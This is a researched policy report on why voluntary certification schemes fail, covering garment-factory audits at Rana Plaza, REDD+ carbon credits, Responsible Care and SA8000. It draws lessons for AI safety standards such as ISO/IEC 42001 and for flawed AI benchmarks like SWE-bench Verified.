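# Failures of voluntary certification schemes and their lessons for AI safety standards

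## How voluntary certification works and what counts as a failure

Certification is a declaration by an outside body that a product, a person, a process or an organisation's management system meets a set of requirements. After issuing the certificate, the certifier often continues to check compliance, and Standards Portal's guide *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* calls this surveillance. Certification is voluntary when no law obliges a firm to seek it. The requirements then usually come from a private standard, which a non-state body writes and firms adopt without legal obligation. Such schemes exist for forests, fisheries, chemical plants, factory labour and much else. The most widespread environmental scheme, ISO 14001, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries in 2010, according to *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash's (2013) review of research on voluntary environmental programmes.

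The people who act on a certificate (buyers, workers, patients, insurers, regulators) are its relying parties. They mostly cannot inspect the firm themselves, so they rely on the certificate instead. A wrong certificate can be worse than none, because it may lead them to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. For example, the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi held a certificate under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions, when a fire killed more than 250 people there in 2012.

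In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that voluntary consensus standards are the most promising "second-best" approach to governing artificial intelligence, given that practical constraints rule out ideal governance. They draw on the successes of standards in earlier digital technologies. The failures of certification in other industries are also evidence on whether to govern AI this way.

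### The chain from standard to certificate

SA8000 has all the usual links in a certification chain. Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit in New York, is the scheme owner, which means it writes the standard and owns the label. According to SAI's *SA8000® Accreditation Program*, SAI updates the standard and sets the audit procedure but carries out no audits. Audit firms, known as certification bodies, do the audits. Each firm sends an auditor, either an employee or a subcontractor, to the site, reviews the findings and decides whether to issue the certificate.

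Accreditation is a formal finding that a certification body is competent to certify. For SA8000, certification bodies are accredited by Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), a division of SAI, though SAI describes it as independently managed. SAAS assesses a certification body's audit teams, methods, quality control and reports against its own procedure, which covers auditors' qualifications and the number of days an audit must last, and against ISO/IEC 17021, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems.

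In many other schemes a national accreditation body does this work, but certification bodies can operate without accreditation. *How to become a certification body*, a help page of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), leaves the choice to them and describes accreditation as an added level of confidence. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, a workshop report on lessons for AI standards, warn that without accreditation certifiers may apply a standard inconsistently, and firms may then look for the most lenient one. SAI prevents this, at least on paper, by recognising only certificates from bodies that SAAS has accredited.

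*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explanation of that standard by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), calls the arrangement a "chain of trust". Most of the money in this chain moves upwards from the firm. The amounts below come from SAI's *SA8000® Certification Costs* and *SAAS Accreditation Fees*, the latter a schedule in force since January 2026.

| Who pays | Who receives | For what | Amount |
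|---|---|---|---|
| Firm seeking the certificate | SAI | Self-assessment before the audit | $300 |
| Firm seeking the certificate | Certification body | First audit and surveillance audits over three years | About $400–1,500 a day |
| Certification body | Auditor | Carrying out the audit | Salary or subcontractor's fee |
| Certification body | SAI and its division SAAS | Application for accreditation | $10,000 |
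| Certification body | SAI and its division SAAS | Assessment by SAAS | $1,500 per assessor per day, plus $750 per day of travel |
| Certification body | SAI and its division SAAS | Royalty on certificates in force | $44 per single-site certificate per quarter ($55 if multi-site), with a minimum of $1,250 |

Under the auditee-pays model, the firm asks certification bodies for quotes and pays the one it picks. SAI sets the number of audit days centrally, so certification bodies have less room to compete by cutting the audit short, but they still compete on the daily rate. The relying party does not hire the auditor or pay for the certification directly, though a clothing brand that demands SA8000 from its suppliers may bear some of the cost through the price of the goods.

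A certification body with 100 single-site certificates owes SAI $17,600 a year in royalties, and each certificate it withdraws reduces that by $176. SAI, which supervises the certifiers, therefore earns more when they certify more. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies Fee Schedule* (2018) similarly set an annual levy of S$75 per accredited certificate. These sums are small compared with what a scandal could cost a label, so they don't prove laxity, but no organisation in the chain loses fee income by leaving a doubtful certificate in place.

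### Why firms join

A firm that joins a certification scheme takes on costs that the law does not impose, and it needs something in return. Potoski and Prakash explain this exchange with the economic theory of clubs. Some buyers, investors and regulators would reward careful firms if they could tell them from careless ones, but a firm's own claims are hard to believe. A label partly solves this problem. Only members may use it, and one member's use takes nothing away from another's.

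Firms often seek certification because their buyers ask for it. Potoski and Prakash found in earlier work that high adoption of ISO 14001 in importing countries encourages firms in exporting countries to adopt it too, which suggests that demand for certification passes down supply chains. Small suppliers may have little choice, but their participation still counts as voluntary because the pressure comes from a customer rather than the law. Shoppers exert less pressure. In one study cited in the review, information about a programme to reduce water pollution made women more likely to buy the clothes concerned but had no effect on men or on customers of outlet stores.

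Companies in an industry also share a reputation, so one company's accident damages its competitors. Large companies have the most to lose, so they tend to take the lead in founding industry schemes. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, began this way.

Another motive for voluntary programmes is to head off regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured what people wanted, not what legislatures went on to do, but the officials' response is hard to dismiss. Potoski and Prakash accept that pre-emption happens but doubt that it explains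 voluntary programmes as a whole, since campaigning organisations that distrust business have founded their own schemes, and a programme that began as a way to avoid regulation may later become a serious one.

Joining can also bring gentler treatment from existing regulators. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no favours to firms that joined 33/50, its voluntary programme. But inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms, according to a 2008 study by Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam that the review reports.

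All these rewards come from holding the certificate, so a firm that obtains it without doing the work gets the same rewards at a lower cost until someone finds out.

### False passes, missed harms and lapses

When a certified firm later causes harm, the problem may be the audit, the standard or what the firm did after it was certified.

A false pass is a certificate for a firm or product that does not meet the standard. The firm may have hidden the evidence, the auditor may have missed it, or the auditor may have seen it and passed the firm anyway. Potoski and Prakash call it "shirking" when a firm joins a programme but does not meet its obligations, and they stress that the remedy depends on the cause. Monitoring and penalties suit a firm that shirks because it benefits from doing so. They do less for a small supplier that joined because a customer insisted and lacks the staff or knowledge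 to comply.

A missed harm occurs when a firm meets every requirement and its certificate is accurate, but the requirements do not cover what goes wrong. Management-system standards are prone to this because they certify how an organisation plans and documents its work, not the safety of what it produces. Better auditing does not fix this problem. In the extreme case, a programme imposes no real obligations, so full compliance means nothing. A sound standard can also weaken to this point. Potoski and Prakash point out that reputations change slowly, so a sponsor can quietly dilute its rules and still benefit for a while from its earlier reputation.

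A lapse occurs when a firm meets an adequate standard on the day of the audit but later stops meeting it. Surveillance audits are meant to catch lapses. How often they are needed depends on how quickly the certified thing changes. This is one reason Narayanan and colleagues recommend that US government agencies set up processes to re-test AI systems as they change.

To tell these failures apart after an accident, an investigator has to know what the standard required, what state the firm was in on the day of the audit, and what state it was in when the harm occurred. The firm's state on the day of the audit is often the hardest to establish, because the main record of it is the report of the auditor whose work is in doubt. An accident may also happen without any of these failures, since a standard can reduce a risk without removing it, and some firms that comply fully will still have accidents.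 Judging a scheme therefore requires the accident rate among the firms it certifies, because a single disaster shows only that certification does not guarantee safety, which few schemes claim it does.

### The chance that a certified firm is unsafe

Let *u* be the share of applicants that are unsafe, *c* the probability that the audit catches an unsafe applicant, and *r* the probability that it wrongly rejects a safe one. The chance that a firm holding the certificate is unsafe is then

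*P*(unsafe | certified) = *u*(1 − *c*) / [*u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)]

The numerator is the share of applicants that are unsafe and certified, and the denominator is the share that are certified, whether safe or not.

Suppose that 100 firms apply for certification and 20 of them are unsafe. If the audit catches half of the unsafe firms and rejects no safe ones, 10 unsafe firms and 80 safe firms pass. A buyer choosing at random would face a 20% risk of picking an unsafe firm among the applicants, but about 11% among the certified firms. An audit that caught 90% of the unsafe firms would reduce that risk to 2 in 82, or about 2.4%.

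Rejecting more firms does not necessarily make the certified group safer. If the same audit also rejected a tenth of the safe firms, 72 of them would pass instead of 80, and the unsafe share among certified firms would rise slightly, to about 12%. An audit that rejected safe and unsafe firms at the same rate would leave the share at 20%, whatever that rate was. The mix of applicants matters as much as the audit. If certification attracted the firms that most need to look trustworthy (adverse selection), so that half of all applicants were unsafe, the original audit would leave a third of the certified firms unsafe.

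The formula covers gaps in the standard as well as false passes. An audit catches an unsafe firm only if the danger breaches one of the standard's requirements and the auditor notices the breach, so *c* is the product of those two probabilities. It is 0.5 if a flawless auditor applies a standard that covers half of the dangers, or if the standard is complete but the auditor misses half of the breaches. In both cases 11% of certified firms are unsafe, though the remedies differ. The formula describes the day a certificate is issued, so it leaves out later lapses. If 5% of the 80 safe firms become unsafe before the next visit, 14 of the 90 certified firms are unsafe, or about 16%.

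A scheme's own records are not enough to work out *u* or *c*. The audit in the example issues 90 certificates and 10 rejections. An audit that faced 10 unsafe applicants and caught all of them would produce the same totals, but none of its certified firms would be unsafe. Both audits would publish the same pass rate, so telling them apart requires a second, independent measurement of the same firms (a backcheck).

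### Why AI researchers collect these cases, and which ones count

Several groups concerned with AI policy studied other industries at about the same time. The report by Narayanan and colleagues drew on workshops held between July and October 2022, which covered banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. Early in 2023 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) asked experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics how certification succeeds and fails in their fields. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because it depends on settled standards and assessment techniques.

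The largest collection of case studies came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky (2023) offered to pay for concise studies of standards that serve social welfare because he believed they could help make AI safety standards work. He thought standards were very hard to design from first principles. They also seemed to him to take a long time to mature and spread, and there might not be enough time if transformative AI arrives soon. He asked for failures as well as successes and gave credit ratings as an example. Much of the economy came to depend on the rating agencies as third-party certifiers, and they misjudged the risk.

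The result was several dozen studies. In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, Karnofsky (2024) lists those with permission to appear and explains that he had not yet written up his reflections on them. The list ranges from Responsible Care and the Forest Stewardship Council to payment-card security and crash tests. Neither he nor the contributors chose schemes at random, so the list can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

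Many entries on the list concern legal regulation. This report counts two related arrangements as evidence about voluntary certification, because their auditing works in the same way. The first is the legally required check by a private auditor. McAllister's *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* describes laws that require firms to hire independent third parties to verify their compliance, and proposes using such checks more where agencies lack the resources to monitor firms. In US programmes of this type, the regulated firm generally also pays the auditor, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The second is the government-run voluntary label, such as Energy Star for efficient appliances. The report notes the legal status of each such case below.

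Cases in which the law requires every firm to be checked provide no evidence about which firms choose to join a voluntary scheme, but they provide a good deal about how auditors behave when the firms they check pay them. Failures of mandatory checks probably apply to voluntary schemes better than successes do, because a mandatory check usually has the backing of a regulator that can punish firms, and a voluntary scheme does not. CDEI notes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, but the state sets the safety rules in both fields.

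## Writing criteria that match the harm

An audit's success depends partly on the standard's criteria, which are written before any auditor visits a firm. The people who write them may leave out a danger, as happened with Bangladesh's garment factories, or choose a measure that does not track the harm, as happened with forest carbon credits. People writing AI standards could make either mistake.

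### The audits at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people. According to *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign, its designers had not planned for industrial use with heavy machinery, and its upper floors broke building regulations. At least 29 international brands bought from the factories. Auditors had visited several times, and details of their work at two factories, Phantom Apparel and New Wave, later became public.

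The Indian affiliate of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, audited Phantom Apparel in June 2012, spending three auditor-days on site. The audit followed the 2009 code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a platform on which companies monitor their suppliers, and was commissioned by a BSCI member. BSCI stresses that it awards no official seal. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* explains that BSCI enters the results in a database, where other members can see them and they stay valid for three years. (ECCHR, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, later helped bring a complaint about the audit.) For a buyer looking up a supplier, such an entry serves much the same purpose as a certificate.

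The audit company Bureau Veritas audited New Wave in 2011 and 2012 for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, which had its own Supplier Code. According to *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025), the auditors reported 30 violations, including New Wave's failure to produce a business licence. They also noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of the illegally built floors in their report. Loblaw did not follow up on any of the violations.

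After the collapse, the companies said that nobody had asked the auditors to check the structure. TÜV Rheinland said that its audits had not been about construction defects, and repeated this in its *Bangladesh* (2018). It also said that the BSCI system did not cover fire and building safety, according to Human Rights Watch's *Germany Paved Way Revamping Social Audits, Italy Should Follow* (2018). Loblaw's executive chairman gave the same explanation for the audits at New Wave. Doorey points out that Loblaw could have ordered an audit that covered structural integrity but chose Bureau Veritas's "basic audit".

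ECCHR and its partners filed a complaint about the Phantom Apparel audit with Germany's National Contact Point, the government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD's summary, mediation failed because the two sides disagreed too deeply about social audits. The office then closed the case with a statement in June 2018. By TÜV Rheinland's account, the office accepted that the building's structure lay outside the audit and found no evidence that auditors without training in structural analysis could have recognised the risk of collapse.

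That is a fair defence of people trained to check wages and working hours, but it is harder to reconcile with what they wrote. Kelly and colleagues quote the Phantom Apparel report as noting "good construction quality" and stating that the factory had its legal approvals "as required by law". A buyer who read this had no reason to order a separate structural survey. If the auditors had kept to their scope and left the building out of the report, buyers could at least have seen that the audit had not covered it.

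The codes were broader than the audits. BSCI's code required a "safe and healthy workplace", and under its guidelines, factories were supposed to inspect their buildings regularly. Loblaw's code required suppliers to keep a safe workplace and obey all applicable laws. An illegal upper floor breaches both codes. Whoever turned the codes into checklists for auditors left out the buildings' structure. Relying parties usually read the code, but they are protected only against the problems the checklist covers.

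The danger was foreseeable. In 2005 the Spectrum factory, in the same area of Dhaka, collapsed after its owners had illegally added five floors to a four-storey building, and 64 workers died. Auditors had repeatedly checked that factory too, including for BSCI. BSCI responded that control of a building's construction was beyond buyers' responsibilities and the scope of social audits, though it said its members had increased their efforts. Two more buildings in Dhaka collapsed in 2006 and 2010 after unauthorised work on their upper floors, but the audits still didn't cover structural safety in 2013.

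Audit firms also have a legal reason to prefer narrow criteria. Bangladeshi workers sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario, and the province's appeal court ruled against them in 2018. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the court found that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty of care because it had not undertaken to inspect the building's structural integrity. An audit firm that agrees to check for a danger may become liable for missing it, so leaving the danger out of the contract is safer for the firm.

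BSCI revised its code in 2014 to make firms responsible for the stability and safety of their buildings and equipment. TÜV Rheinland later carried out a one-day BSCI audit at Multifabs, another factory in Dhaka, and gave it a B, the second-highest grade, for health and safety. In July 2017 a boiler exploded there and killed 13 people. Kelly and colleagues conclude from the audit summary that the auditors judged the machinery by whether a maintenance schedule existed and did not inspect it. Even the Bangladesh Accord, a much stricter inspection programme that began after Rana Plaza, left boilers to the government. A criterion therefore has to specify the evidence required as well as the danger, because "equipment is safe" can mean that an engineer has tested the boiler or only that a manager has shown the auditor a document.

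### How a forest earns carbon credits

The criteria for forest carbon credits address the right harm, the loss of forest, but they depend on a number that nobody can observe.

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. Many credits come from REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) projects, which protect forests that people would otherwise clear. Many of these projects are certified under the Verified Carbon Standard, which is run by the non-profit Verra. In 2021 REDD+ projects supplied two-thirds of the 227.7 million land-use credits traded (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*).

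The process begins with the developer's forecast of how much forest would disappear without the project. This is the baseline. After some years the developer measures how much forest has actually gone, and an independent auditor verifies the result. Leaving aside deductions, such as those for clearing that merely moves elsewhere, the scheme then issues

credits = (predicted loss − observed loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare

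Suppose the baseline is 1,000 hectares, the observed loss is 400 hectares, and each hectare cleared would release 500 tonnes. The project earns (1,000 − 400) × 500 = 300,000 credits. But if farmers and loggers would have cleared only 450 hectares without the project, it saved 50 hectares, and only 25,000 of the credits are real. The result depends heavily on the true counterfactual, meaning the loss that would have occurred without the project:

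| True loss without the project | Forest actually saved | Real credits | Share of the 300,000 issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ha | 600 ha | 300,000 | 100% |
| 900 ha | 500 ha | 250,000 | 83% |
| 450 ha | 50 ha | 25,000 | 8% |
| 400 ha | 0 ha | 0 | 0% |

All four rows look identical to the auditor. Satellite images can confirm that 400 hectares are gone, and tree measurements can support the 500-tonne figure. The auditor can also check that the developer used an approved method to calculate the baseline. But no one can observe what would have happened to the forest without the project, so the auditor may do everything correctly and still approve 275,000 credits that correspond to no reduction in emissions.

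Each extra hectare in the baseline earns the developer another 500 credits but saves no forest. West and colleagues suggest that some developers may have inflated their baselines for this reason, but they also give more innocent explanations. Many baselines extrapolate from past deforestation, which may have been unusually high. In the Brazilian Amazon, for instance, government policies helped to cut forest loss sharply between 2004 and 2012, and projects whose baselines reflected the earlier rates probably got credit for some of that fall. Developers also tended to fix a baseline for ten years, so it did not reflect later changes in the pressures on the forest.

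### Testing the baselines afterwards

West and colleagues compared baselines with what later happened in similar forests. They started with 27 projects certified under Verra's standard in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of areas without a project, chosen so that its deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They used later deforestation in the synthetic control to estimate how much forest the site would have lost without the project. They discarded five of the 31 sites because the match was poor, which left 26.

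Only six of the 26 sites showed evidence of reduced deforestation. These included half of the Peruvian sites, but no sites in the three African countries. The researchers had enough public information on 18 projects to estimate how many of their credits reflected real reductions. Those projects were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which the researchers judged 5.5 million, or 6.2%, to be real. (The version published in *Science* gives 6.1%.) By November 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions, almost three times the number the researchers judged to be real.

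Critics soon disputed the estimate. Verra's technical review, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), dated the day after the paper was published, called its conclusions "patently unreliable", partly because the sample was small compared with the 93 REDD projects on Verra's registry. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) called for the paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Five of the rebuttal's eleven authors work for a company that sells data for monitoring such projects, and another is an unpaid member of a Verra advisory group, but their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

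One concerns the satellite data. Suppose the data detect a share *R*<sub>d</sub> of real clearing and wrongly mark a share *R*<sub>f</sub> of standing forest as cleared. For an area *A* that has really lost *D* hectares, the measured loss is *R*<sub>d</sub>*D* + *R*<sub>f</sub>(*A* − *D*). Subtracting the measured loss in a project from that in a control of the same size gives

measured saving = true saving × (*R*<sub>d</sub> − *R*<sub>f</sub>)

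Mitchard and colleagues put the two rates at 0.19 and 0.08 in the dry woodlands of southern and eastern Africa. A project there that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped 11% of it. In wet tropical forest, the rates are 0.83 and 0.002, so the data understate the reduction by only about 17%.

Mitchard and colleagues also dispute the controls. One Congolese project protected dense rainforest inside a logging concession, but three of the four areas in its synthetic control were mostly savanna, and none had a logging concession. The model also left out distance to roads, which earlier research had identified as the most important driver of deforestation. When they removed one filter from the selection of control areas, seven sites switched between apparent success and failure. One Colombian project went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control to losing 2,500 hectares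 more.

The test West and colleagues used to catch bad controls could miss large errors. They accepted a control if, at the end of a trial period before the project began, its deforestation differed from the site's by less than 0.5% of the site's total area. Ten of the sites had lost less than 0.5% of their area in total, so a control at those sites could be wrong by more than 100% and still pass. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed.

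Finally, the critics found two calculation errors. The study compared real reductions with the credits that projects expected to earn rather than the smaller number they had issued, and its baselines included some clearing from before the projects began. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%.

Correcting the calculation errors changes the original finding little. Dividing 9.8% by 0.83 to allow for the satellite error in wet forest raises the share to about 12%. The African correction is much larger, but it multiplies an estimated effect of zero, so it changes nothing unless the poor data also hid real effects. The objection to the controls is more serious because no multiplier can correct a bad comparison, so the true share remains uncertain and is possibly well above 12%.

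Other research also points to some real conservation. West and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Guizar-Coutiño and others, which compared small squares of forest and found annual deforestation of 0.2% in REDD+ sites and 0.4% in matched areas. They reply that this reduction is still well below what the projects claimed. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached the conclusion in its title by using synthetic controls on a larger sample of 52 projects in 12 countries. It now seems likely that many projects protect some forest but that the scheme has issued far too many credits for it.

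The dispute is awkward for Verra's standard whichever side is right. If researchers with years of satellite images cannot agree on what would have happened without a project, a developer's advance forecast is unlikely to be precise enough to support a credit count exact to the tonne. Buyers see none of this uncertainty. In Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, West said that companies trading in certified offsets might simply trust the certification and unknowingly mislead their own customers. Honest projects suffer as well. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that two outside scientists, Julia Jones and Simon Lewis, warned that credits without real reductions behind them threaten funding for forest conservation.

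West and colleagues discuss two ways to write a better criterion. One is a dynamic baseline, which the scheme updates from deforestation in control areas as the project runs. In 2021, Verra was already considering this for future projects. It removes the need to forecast, but suitable control areas may not exist, and a developer could damage them to make its project look better. The other is to have government agencies set baselines for a whole region. These may still miss recent changes, but the developer no longer chooses the number that determines its income. I expect regional baselines to help most where developers inflated their own, and less where everyone used the same bad forecast in good faith.

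### Who writes the criteria

Both cases raise the suspicion of capture, meaning that the firms a standard is supposed to restrain control its content or enforcement. Companies wrote or ran the codes used at Rana Plaza. Kelly and colleagues argue that such codes put the obligations on suppliers and left out the buyers' own conduct, such as the prices they pay and the deadlines they set. Covering that conduct would have cost the companies that wrote the codes money. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Mark Anner, who found that the prices paid to Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% between 2013 and 2018, while buyers were asking those suppliers for safer factories.

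Verra earns a fee on each carbon credit it issues, much as SAI does on each SA8000 certificate, so stricter baseline rules would reduce its income as well as the developers'. This incentive does not prove that Verra deliberately chose lax rules.

Mueller and Yoo argue for letting industry write AI standards because it often knows the most about the technology. They concede that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, but add that those best able to represent the public often lack the knowledge to write workable rules. They note that some standards bodies are consortia made up mostly of companies, while others include academics and civil society, and that a body's rules on agendas and voting affect what it produces. They think careful design of these bodies, with government support, can limit capture.

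Rana Plaza partly supports the argument that standards need technical experts from industry. Social auditors did not know how to assess a building's structure, and a committee of labour campaigners would have needed engineers to write that criterion. But companies could pay for this expertise, and Loblaw could have ordered a structural audit. After the Spectrum collapse, BSCI's members could see without an engineer's help that illegal floors could kill people, but they lacked a reason to put the danger in scope and accept the cost. Technical experts from industry can explain how to test for a danger, but if they also decide which dangers count, the standard will tend to omit those that are expensive to fix.

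In Europe, the people who write AI standards can help decide what the law requires in practice. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard intended to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the law, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

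### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI certificate that large companies display most often. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it as a management-system standard in December 2023. According to CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue the certificates.

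A company with such a certificate has had an outside auditor examine its process for finding and managing risks. CEPA says the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free of bias. The listed requirements do not set a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. A company could identify and assess a serious risk, record a decision to accept it and release the model, and an auditor might find all its paperwork in order. The certificate would be accurate even if the model then caused the harm the company had identified.

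A certificate may also cover only part of the company named on it. CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. A certificate for a cloud service need not cover the teams that train the company's most capable models. TÜV Rheinland's audit at Rana Plaza similarly examined a single tenant, although the whole building was dangerous. Buyers therefore need to check which products and teams a certificate covers before relying on it.

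One good reason to write a standard this way is that detailed technical requirements date quickly, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, while a duty to assess risks still makes sense for the next model. Another is that a smaller company may have no orderly process until a standard requires one. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given it structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001 is a reasonable match for a customer worried about how a supplier handles complaints or keeps records. But someone who wants to know whether a frontier AI developer's model can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers needs a standard that requires a test of the model and defines what result counts as failure.

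### When the test itself is wrong

Even a numerical test can fail in ways that are hard to see from the score. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely quoted tests of AI coding ability, gives a model real software problems and runs automated tests on its solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

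OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the problems it did not examine. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

These two faults push the score in opposite directions. A model may fail a problem it solved correctly in an unexpected way, while one that remembers the accepted solution from training passes. Readers cannot tell from the score alone how far the faults offset each other, and a higher score may reflect better memory as much as better programming.

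SWE-bench Verified measures ability and was not designed as a safety certificate, but a safety test could have the same faults with worse consequences. If a developer had to show that its model could not carry out some dangerous task, a grader that rejected correct solutions would make the model look safer than it was. The error would favour the developer, who would have little reason to look for it. OpenAI found the faulty coding tests by rechecking problems that models had failed. A safety standard would need to require someone other than the developer to do the same check on every reassuring result.

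## Deciding who may join and what joining commits them to

Good criteria achieve little if firms can use the label without meeting them. A scheme owner has to decide what a firm must show before it joins, what it must do afterwards and what happens if it doesn't. If joining is easy and the scheme never expels anyone, the label is most useful to firms that want to conceal poor practices.

### Which firms gain from a weak label

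Suppose a scheme charges $10,000 to join. A careful firm would have to spend another $20,000 to meet the standard, and the label would bring it $50,000 in extra business. A careless firm would have to spend $300,000 to meet the standard, and the label would be worth $200,000 to it because its customers and insurers have more reason to worry. If the scheme enforces its standard, the careful firm joins and gains $20,000. The careless firm would lose $110,000 by joining, so it stays out. If the scheme checks nothing, neither firm has to spend anything to comply, so the careful firm gains $40,000 by joining and the careless firm gains $190,000.

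When the careless firm joins, that is adverse selection. As a member, it is also a free rider, because it benefits from a reputation that other members work to maintain. Non-members can free ride too if the scheme improves the public's view of the whole industry.

Weak enforcement also tempts the careful firm. Having paid the fee, a member that cares only about money complies if

cost of compliance < chance of expulsion × value of the label

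The careful firm would save $20,000 by ignoring the standard but would risk losing a label worth $50,000, so it complies only if the chance of expulsion is above 40%.

Certification can become less reliable when more unsafe firms apply, even if the audit stays the same. In the earlier example, raising the unsafe share of applicants from a fifth to a half raised the unsafe share of certified firms from one in nine to one in three. To get back to one in nine, the audit would have to catch 87.5% of the unsafe applicants instead of 50%.

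### Responsible Care without inspectors

The US chemical industry started Responsible Care to repair its reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and other accidents followed. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could fix the problem alone. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made participation in Responsible Care a condition of membership.

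*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes what members committed to. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one.

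To find out whether the programme worked anyway, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database in which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business:

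relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than a typical plant of its size and type. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Members polluted more than non-members in the same line of business, and they were more often in dirty lines of business. They were also larger and better known, which fits the idea that firms join to protect their reputations. After 1990, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of other firms. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and improvement sped up once the programme began, but non-members accounted for the acceleration. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it.

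The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

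The study also provides less clear evidence of adverse selection than its later reputation suggests. The association was more than a century old in 1989, and its existing members had to adopt the programme to stay in it. Their poor record in 1990 therefore partly reflects who already belonged. King and Lenox looked for dirty firms rushing to join afterwards, or clean ones leaving, and found neither. They found that the programme started with many poor performers and had no means of removing them.

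Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem that firms choose whether to join. In one method, they predicted a firm's participation from whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. In a sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so members' plants were between three and four years behind. The method works only if earlier membership affects pollution through Responsible Care alone, which is debatable because firms that join trade associations early may differ in other ways.

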